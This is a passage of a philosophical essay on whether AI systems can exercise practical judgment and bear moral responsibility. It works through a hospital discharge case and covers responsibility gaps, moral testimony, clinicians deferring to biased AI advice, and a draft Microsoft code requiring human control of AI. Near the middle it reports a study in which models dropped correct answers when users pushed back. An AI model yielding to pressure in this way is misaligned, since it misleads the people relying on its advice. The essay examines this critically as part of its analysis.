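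For the second condition, Yang uses Aristotle's list of the particulars an agent may not know, such as what he is doing, to whom, with what instrument and for what result (1111a3–5). He adds that the moral significance of an action is an important part of its result, and that we grasp this significance through feelings such as fear, pity and shame. A robot firefighter may give saving lives a very high value, but it does not know what it is like to have a family waiting at home. Yang concludes that machines without conscious experience would lack moral perception and so could not be responsible.

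Aristotle's text does not support this very well. Just before the list, he says that every wicked person is ignorant of what he ought to do, and that we blame people for this sort of ignorance (1110b28–1111a1). Only ignorance of the particulars excuses. If a man knows that he is giving his wife three doses of a drug that will harm her but sees nothing wrong in it, Aristotle would call him wicked rather than excuse him for his poor moral perception. Yang therefore needs a reason to excuse the machine for what we condemn in a person. He might say that the man could have learned to see the wrong and the machine never could. The condition would then depend on what an agent is able to learn, and Yang would have to show that learning to see such wrongs requires feeling. The exhausted consultant feels nothing but knows exactly why the patient must stay, which is some evidence that using such knowledge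 does not require feeling.

Yang also argues from reliability. If a machine gets 95 percent of its ethical judgments right, it will get every judgment right in only about 77 percent of decisions that involve five judgments (0.95⁵), and in about 60 percent of those that involve ten. He suggests that we would need something like 99.99 percent accuracy before we could trust a machine to decide alone. The arithmetic is correct if the errors are independent and nobody catches one along the way. But it applies equally to people, and no ward sister is right 99.99 percent of the time. She can do her job without that accuracy because she notices on Friday that Thursday's plan isn't working. A system that could do this wouldn't need 99.99 percent accuracy either.

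### Blaming and punishing machines

The Gradient's article argues that it could be appropriate to blame future machines. A robot that works among people will sometimes make moral mistakes, and it will have to respond to criticism to correct them. The article calls the state that prompts this correction *machine guilt*. The robot represents that it did something wrong and how serious it was, and these representations make it revise how it values its possible actions. It can do all this without feeling pain. If blame is partly meant to get a wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong and do better, such a robot could deserve blame within the domain it was built for. We could even do something like punish it, for example by disabling it in a way that expresses condemnation, though the article accepts that this might not strictly count as punishment because the robot would not suffer harm.

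Yang compares punishing a machine to kicking a rock that has rolled downhill and injured someone. The comparison doesn't fit a robot with machine guilt, because the robot, unlike the rock, changes its behaviour in response to what it was criticised for. But Yang also argues that victims want more than a lower chance of the wrong happening again. They want the wrongdoer to bear some burden and to recognise what he did to them, and the daughter would get neither from hearing that an engineer had adjusted the system's parameters.

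The Gradient answers that we should distrust our wish for wrongdoers to suffer if we have it only because we enjoy their suffering. That is fair, but the daughter may just want the person who sent her mother home to be sorry rather than to suffer. It is hard to be sorry without minding what happened, and whether a machine could mind without being conscious is the same dispute as the one between Véliz and Semler about feeling the pull of a reason.

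People's reactions do not settle what a machine deserves. In an experiment described by The Gradient, a robot called Robovie wrongly told people that they had lost a game. Afterwards, 65 percent of them held it accountable to some degree, while none would have held a vending machine accountable. But researchers were secretly controlling Robovie, so most of them were blaming something that had decided nothing. People may also unfairly blame a human. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher worries about cases in which people want to punish someone for what a robot did but find nobody suitable. According to The Gradient, he fears that they will look for a scapegoat, such as a programmer who did nothing wrong.

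Responding properly to blame also includes rejecting undeserved blame, a safeguard for machine guilt that the article does not develop much. A machine that revised its values whenever anyone blamed it would end up with the values of whoever complained most. The family who were angry with the consultant for keeping their mother in hospital were mistaken, and a good adviser should hear them out without changing her practice.

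### Companies and committees

We already hold companies responsible, even though they have no feelings. Courts fine them, customers boycott them, and newspapers demand that they apologise. One might think machines could be responsible in the same way.

The comparison is most interesting where a group does something that none of its members chose. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses a case in which a vote leads to a pay cut, and other writers have described the same problem with juries and tenure committees. Suppose a panel of three on the ward votes on whether a patient is fit, whether she has support and whether she will get the right medicines, and sends her home only if a majority says yes to each question.

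| Member | Fit? | Support at home? | Medicines safe? | Own view on discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Second doctor | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Ward sister | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Panel discharges her |

The panel sends the woman home even though every member thinks she should stay. If she comes to harm, each member can truthfully say they were against it. People who feel wronged by such a decision may be unable to find anyone responsible for it, as Da Silva notes, so responsibility gaps can arise without computers.

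The panel itself might seem responsible, since it could explain its decision from the minutes, change its voting rule, apologise and pay compensation. Yang thinks that the responsibility of companies depends on that of people, because people ultimately bear the consequences. The panel's responsibility doesn't seem to be simply the sum of what each member did wrong, since the table shows that none of them voted for discharge. But Yang is right that a panel has members who can be ashamed of what it did and decide to change it, whereas a language model has no members.

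We could count the developers and the hospital's staff as part of the system, but the system would then be an organisation that uses software. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap always reduces to one of two older problems. Either many people each contributed a little, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, or we have to accept that groups can be responsible as groups. If he is right, the hospital can learn more about who should answer for the overdose from how we treat companies than from theories of machine minds.

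### Vulnerability

Vallor and Vierkant also compare AI systems to companies, but they think both lack something. They first reject Matthias's view that the special problem with AI is a lack of knowledge and control. People often don't know why they acted as they did, and many influences on their choices are outside their control, yet we still hold one another responsible. In Vallor and Vierkant's example, a clinician misses a diagnosis and cannot say why, even in hindsight, but nobody doubts that she must answer to the patient.

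They follow philosophers who think blame is partly meant to make people more responsible in future. On this view, being responsible is a skill we have to keep up, more like being good at mountain biking than being lactose intolerant. We learn it from other people's anger and gratitude, and from our own shame. The clinician sees how hurt her patient is, and next time she may check with a colleague first. This works because she is vulnerable to the patient's reaction, as the patient was to her decision.

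Now suppose an AI system makes the diagnosis, and the nearest medical professional only checks samples of its results. The software cannot feel shame, and the professional is one of a large team, none of whom has met the patient. When no one is suitably exposed to the patient's response, Vallor and Vierkant say there is a *vulnerability gap*. In another version of the case, one doctor has invented, built and deployed the system herself, and she gives the patient its wrong diagnosis. She is clearly the one who must answer for it, even though she may have no idea why it was wrong.

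That last version is the most useful, because the system in it is no more vulnerable than before. The doctor closes the gap by standing in the right relation to the patient. Putting a person in front of the machine is not enough. An airline clerk may be upset by a stranded passenger's anger, but if an automated system has cancelled and rebooked the flights and she cannot change anything, her being upset doesn't help either of them. The hospital should therefore ensure that whoever talks to the daughter has the power to change how the ward uses the system.

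Vallor and Vierkant make a good case that vulnerability helps people become more responsible and trust one another. Their case gives less support to the claim that judging requires vulnerability. Almost no one's reactions can affect the dying aunt, and judicial immunity exists to protect judges from some reactions. A defender could say that the aunt and the judges learned to judge while they were still exposed to other people's reactions. That is probably true, but it is a claim about how people acquire judgment, and a machine might acquire it differently.

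### What present systems can do

The system's sentence about taking full responsibility is easy to produce because people often write such sentences. If Enoch is right that taking responsibility is like promising, whoever does it must be able to owe something afterwards. An actor who says "I promise" on stage doesn't owe anyone anything. Vallor and Vierkant give an example of what a person might owe. If I borrow a friend's car and park it safely, and a passing driver damages it, I am not to blame, but I ought to tell my friend what I saw and help her report it to the police.

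In many deployments a language model can do very little of this. Its weights don't change after the conversation ends, so the next registrar who submits a similar file may get the same bad advice. If the system had said it would be more careful next time, that would have been false. It has no money, licence or reputation that it could care about losing.

The hospital could improve on this by letting the system keep a record of its advice and reasons, and return to each case when the outcome is known. After the overdose, the system could search for other patients whose carers seem confused and warn their wards the same day. This would be a real form of amends, and some people who say they take responsibility do less. The system would still have nothing to lose, but the daughter might care less about that than about the other patients.

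Researchers can test the weaker requirement, that a judge should stand by a verdict until there is a reason to change it. In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) had a user dispute the answers that GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to questions in mathematics and medicine. The models adopted the user's view in about 58 percent of cases. They moved from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44 percent of all cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15 percent. Most of the changes were therefore improvements, but a model that agreed with everybody would also improve whenever the user was right. The models gave up correct answers most often when the user's objection included a citation, which at least looks like a reason to change an answer.

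These models are old now, and the questions had correct answers, which the discharge case may not have. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added persuasive sentences to accounts of quarrels and found little effect, but those sentences were there from the start, and nobody challenged the verdict afterwards. The hospital could challenge its own system twice, once by pleading for the bed and once by reporting that the tablets are in a locked dispenser. A system with its own judgment should hold firm against the plea and reconsider when it gets the new information, while one that gives way both times is like the family friend.

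It is also unclear what would be taking responsibility. The same weights may be producing advice for thousands of hospitals at once, and this hospital may replace the model in August. A surgeon who forgets an operation can still read the notes, apologise and pay damages, because she has the same name, body and licence as when she operated. A company still owes damages after all the staff involved have left, because the law treats it as the same company. If the daughter complains in September, the new model can read the old one's records and print an apology, but there is no settled view yet on whether it would be apologising for its own advice or the old model's.

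## When a person adopts the system's output

Hospitals do not usually let a language model discharge patients. The model gives advice, but a doctor signs the form and must answer to the family if they complain, even if the hospital has since replaced the model. So perhaps the model's advice is not yet a practical judgment, and becomes part of one when a person adopts it and takes responsibility for it. Buchanan gives an early version of this idea, in which a manager accepts responsibility for a program that can explain itself.

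This proposal would let a defender of premise 1 keep her conditions without having to conclude that nobody judged the case. But a doctor can sign a form in seconds, so the proposal depends on what the doctor has to do before signing.

### Three doctors

A doctor who adopts the system's advice as her own should presumably understand the reasons for it well enough to explain why the husband's question matters and what would make it matter less. She should also have been able to decide otherwise and have had a fair chance of noticing if the system had missed something important.

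Suppose the system gives the advice labelled Cited, and three doctors deal with it differently:

- *Dr Adams* signs without reading it.
- *Dr Bell* reads the reason, finds the nurse's line in the file and asks the husband which tablets his wife takes in the morning. He can't say, so she keeps the woman in.
- *Dr Cole* reads the reason and telephones the daughter, who says she is moving in for a fortnight and will handle the tablets. Cole sends the woman home against the advice.

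Adams's patient is safe, but Adams would have signed Missed just as quickly. She is accountable for the advice, since her name is on the form and her colleagues can fairly blame her if something goes wrong, but that isn't enough to make it her judgment. She may have made a separate judgment months ago that the system was good enough to trust. Doctors trust the laboratory's potassium results in the same way, and nobody expects them to repeat the tests. But a doctor still has to decide what to do about a potassium result, while Adams only has to sign the system's advice.

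Bell meets all three conditions, although she might have skimmed past the nurse's line if the system hadn't quoted it. The condition about noticing requires her to look at the patient as well as the advice. It can't require her to find everything herself, because that would rule out learning from a colleague.

Bell's check also helps with the problem of borrowed explanations. Even if the network actually advised against discharge because it was Friday, Bell's decision rests on the husband's confusion, which she confirmed herself. Similarly, a lawyer who has checked a reason herself can give it as her own, whatever happened inside the network. Davies (2026), in *The Virtuous Circle*, overlooks this possibility when he concludes that a profession with a duty to explain the basis of its advice cannot meet that duty through a language model. Davies, himself a lawyer, draws this conclusion after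 reporting that senior counsel at a language model company conceded to him that the reasoning users see is not a causal explanation of the output.

But a person can check only what the system prints. If the same couple had come in on a Tuesday, this system would have advised discharge and not mentioned the husband. Bell would have had no reason to check, and would have had to find the nurse's line without help.

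Cole rejects the system's verdict, but its advice is still part of her judgment because it led her to phone the daughter. Overruling the system does not by itself show judgment. A doctor who discharged the woman out of distrust of computers would have judged this case no better than Adams did, so the hospital can't tell which doctors are exercising judgment by counting how often they disagree with the system.

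The condition about deciding otherwise also needs care. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that someone can be responsible for a choice even if, unknown to him, something would have stopped him from choosing differently. Suppose the hospital's software would have blocked the printing of a discharge letter for this patient. Bell never asked for one, so the block played no part in her decision. She still meets the condition because she would have come to a different view if the husband had correctly listed his wife's tablets.

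### Taking someone's word for it

Adams trusts the system's answer about what she ought to do. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a poor way to settle a moral question, even when the source is reliable. A standard example comes from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. She asks a friend she knows to be trustworthy instead of thinking the issues through herself. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

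If the friend is right, Eleanor has moral knowledge without moral understanding. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys several explanations of what might be wrong with deferring as Eleanor does, including that she should use her own moral understanding and that deferring may damage her character. Hills thinks a virtuous person is an authority on what is right and is "her own moral compass" (quoted in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*), while Eleanor only has access to someone else's.

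*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* adds the Kantian worry that someone who does the right thing merely because she was told to is not acting from duty. On this view, Adams deserves no more moral credit for keeping the woman in hospital than Kant's shopkeeper does for charging fair prices.

A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that testimony gives us at most knowledge, not understanding, but argues that relying on it can be less than ideal without being bad, and that we would not understand any more by ignoring reliable advice. This is right about hospitals. A tired doctor who ignored good advice to exercise her own understanding would endanger a patient for the sake of her own character. Some deference even reflects well on a person. If Adams had known she was too tired to read a file properly and had asked a colleague to decide, most of us would think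 she had acted responsibly.

The philosopher Paulina Sliwa goes further and argues that moral testimony does not differ from other testimony. She also objects that Hills's list of the abilities that make up understanding cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much to understanding. This objection also affects Semler's case for the robot without feelings, which relies on that list. If the list leaves out something that people get only from experience, a robot could have every ability on it and still lack understanding.

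Little of what Bell took from the system was moral testimony. She learned from it that the husband had asked twice what day it was and was in charge of the tablets, and she could see for herself why that was dangerous. Eleanor, by contrast, got only a verdict from her friend. The hospital can avoid much of the problem by requiring the system to give facts and reasons that a doctor can check, although this doesn't help if the doctor doesn't read them.

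Whether Adams understands the advice makes no difference to the patient's care tonight. It matters once the patient's daughter rings and offers to stay for a fortnight, because Adams doesn't know whether the advice still applies. Adams's ignorance also gives the argument against machine judgment an odd consequence. If neither the system nor Adams exercised judgment, then the patient was well looked after without anyone judging what to do for her.

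### How well people review advice

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in which 457 American hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They used chest X-rays and test results to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help, their diagnoses were right 73.0 percent of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while deliberately biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. One of the biased models, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients of 80 or over because of their age.

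In effect, the biased advice turned about 11 correct diagnoses in every 100 into mistakes. The clinicians were able to get those cases right, since they did so without advice. Some of them also saw images marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The images should have helped them spot the bias, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significantly smaller drop than without the images. However, a coloured patch on an X-ray is a poor reason, and a sentence about a husband and some tablets is much easier to check. The clinicians were also answering a survey, so they couldn't go and ask somebody, as Bell did.

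Also in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested classification, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
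| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital whose system is usually right would have trouble telling its careful reviewers from the others. The groups differed more when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The groups were small, though, and some of the images may have been difficult with or without a suggestion.

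Neither experiment was about a moral question. Reading an image is closer to classifying than to deciding what to do. People might trust their own judgment more about a confused husband than about a shadow on a scan, or they might trust it less, since moral mistakes are harder to prove. The hospital could learn more about its own doctors by giving them simulated files, some with advice it knows to be bad, and asking for their reasons. It could also have them write down a provisional view before they see the system's output, which would at least make it harder to work like Adams.

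### Losing the habit

If reviewers need experience to catch mistakes, it matters where the next generation will get it. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman raised this problem in 2022. They write that whether algorithms make judgments is "a quandary we don't have to enter". They argue that algorithms replace human judgments whatever we call their outputs, and that people will gradually lose the ability to judge as a result.

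Eisikovits and Feldman start from Aristotle's view that we acquire virtues by practising them. Suppose a charity for the orphans of police officers rings to ask for a donation. A generous person quickly considers whether the request is genuine, what she can afford this month, what she has already given and how this cause compares with others. She became generous by making many such decisions. People make similar decisions at work when they hire someone, approve a loan or decide on a punishment, and companies and governments are handing these decisions over to software. Eisikovits and Feldman accept that the software's decisions may be fairer than people's. They also say that Aristotle's account of how people acquire virtue, through small adjustments after each case, describes machine learning well, though they doubt that a machine meets his conditions for being virtuous.

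Eisikovits and Feldman's main example is a Pennsylvania judge, Lois Forer. A man they call Michael had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. The minimum sentence for armed robbery was two years. Forer thought the crime was out of character and gave him 11 months, letting him out to work during the day so that he could support his family. He served the sentence and found a new job. But the prosecution appealed, and a higher court ordered the minimum. In their account, Forer imposed the longer sentence and then resigned because she was not allowed to use her own judgment.

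The case clarifies the condition about deciding otherwise. Forer signed the second sentence, but it was not her judgment, because she had already judged the case differently. Bell still exercised her own judgment, even though the software would have blocked her discharge letter, because she agreed with the result. If a hospital forbade its doctors to overrule the system, any doctor who disagreed with it would be in Forer's position.

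The case is weaker evidence that people lose the ability to judge. Forer still had that ability, but the law stopped her from using it. Her example shows how demoralising that can be, which is part of what Eisikovits and Feldman want to establish. Any loss of ability would show up in younger judges who had only ever applied the minimum sentence. Legislatures also pass such laws so that offenders are treated alike, and another man who robbed a taxi in a panic, but had no family and came before a harsher judge, might have been glad of that.

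Eisikovits and Feldman assume that these jobs gave people practice at judging, which is doubtful for a registrar who discharges patients by ticking boxes. They also assume that people stop practising once the system arrives, which is true of Adams but not of Bell. They suggest that the loss may spread, so that a manager who no longer decides whom to hire will become worse at making decisions at home. That is possible, but she would still practise judgment in dealing with her teenage children and ageing father. They doubt that leisure will make up for what people lose at work, partly because no arrangements yet exist to give most people more of it.

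Some later evidence supports their claim about practice. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced it to help doctors spot growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was observational, so the drop may have another cause, such as a change in which patients were examined with the AI. It also concerns a visual skill, and there seems to be little direct evidence on whether people who rely on AI get worse at weighing considerations.

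In Go, by contrast, professional players' decisions improved significantly after programs became better than any human, according to an analysis by Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) of more than 5.8 million moves made between 1950 and 2021. The players studied with the programs but chose their own moves in every game, whereas the Polish doctors had help during the examination itself. Both results are compatible with the idea that people keep a skill if they go on using it and may lose it if they don't, whatever software they have.

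Davies wants law firms to have senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts and explain to juniors why something technically correct was professionally wrong. He thinks juniors can learn judgment by comparing the draft with the correction. If a junior rubber-stamps the draft, the contract may look identical to one that an experienced lawyer has reviewed, until an unusual case arises and a standard term causes a disaster. He also wants practitioners to have the authority to stop using the AI when they sense that something is wrong but can't yet say what, as a good ward sister often does. This takes up senior people's time, which many firms will have bought the system to save.

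### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. Its single overriding objective is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI" (Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*). The code ranks predictable safety and control above unchecked autonomy (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). A model must work within the bounds its operators set, keep its reasoning visible, and not expand its goals by itself. Any other AI system it delegates work to must follow rules at least as strict.

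Microsoft's draft code of conduct says that models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must count any violation of the code as a failure, even if it would have helped them finish a task, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) reports that the draft was not yet in use for training when it was released. Microsoft invited comments for six weeks and planned to publish a revised version toward the end of the year, which would guide its models from 2027.

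Under these rules, the system on the ward would assess and the doctor would command, much as Aristotle divided understanding from practical wisdom. The system would be allowed to point out the husband's question, because the hospital asked for advice about discharge and the question bears on it, but not to cancel the woman's transport without being asked. The division doesn't depend on the system being a poor judge. Microsoft also asserts in the draft that its AI is "not conscious", whereas Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that it is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status, but the hospital could adopt the same division either way. It already makes junior doctors, who are certainly conscious, defer to consultants.

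Rules for models can help with some of the conditions for adopting advice. Visible reasoning gives Bell something to check, and a model that accepts correction lets Cole send the woman home. But no rule for a model can make a doctor look for what is missing from the advice. Adams, who reads nothing, has as much control over the system as Bell and Cole do. Davies suspects that a reputation for safety makes this worse, since people reasonably spend less effort checking a product that its maker presents as safe. A hospital that bought a model trained on the code would still need to find out how many of its doctors work like Adams.
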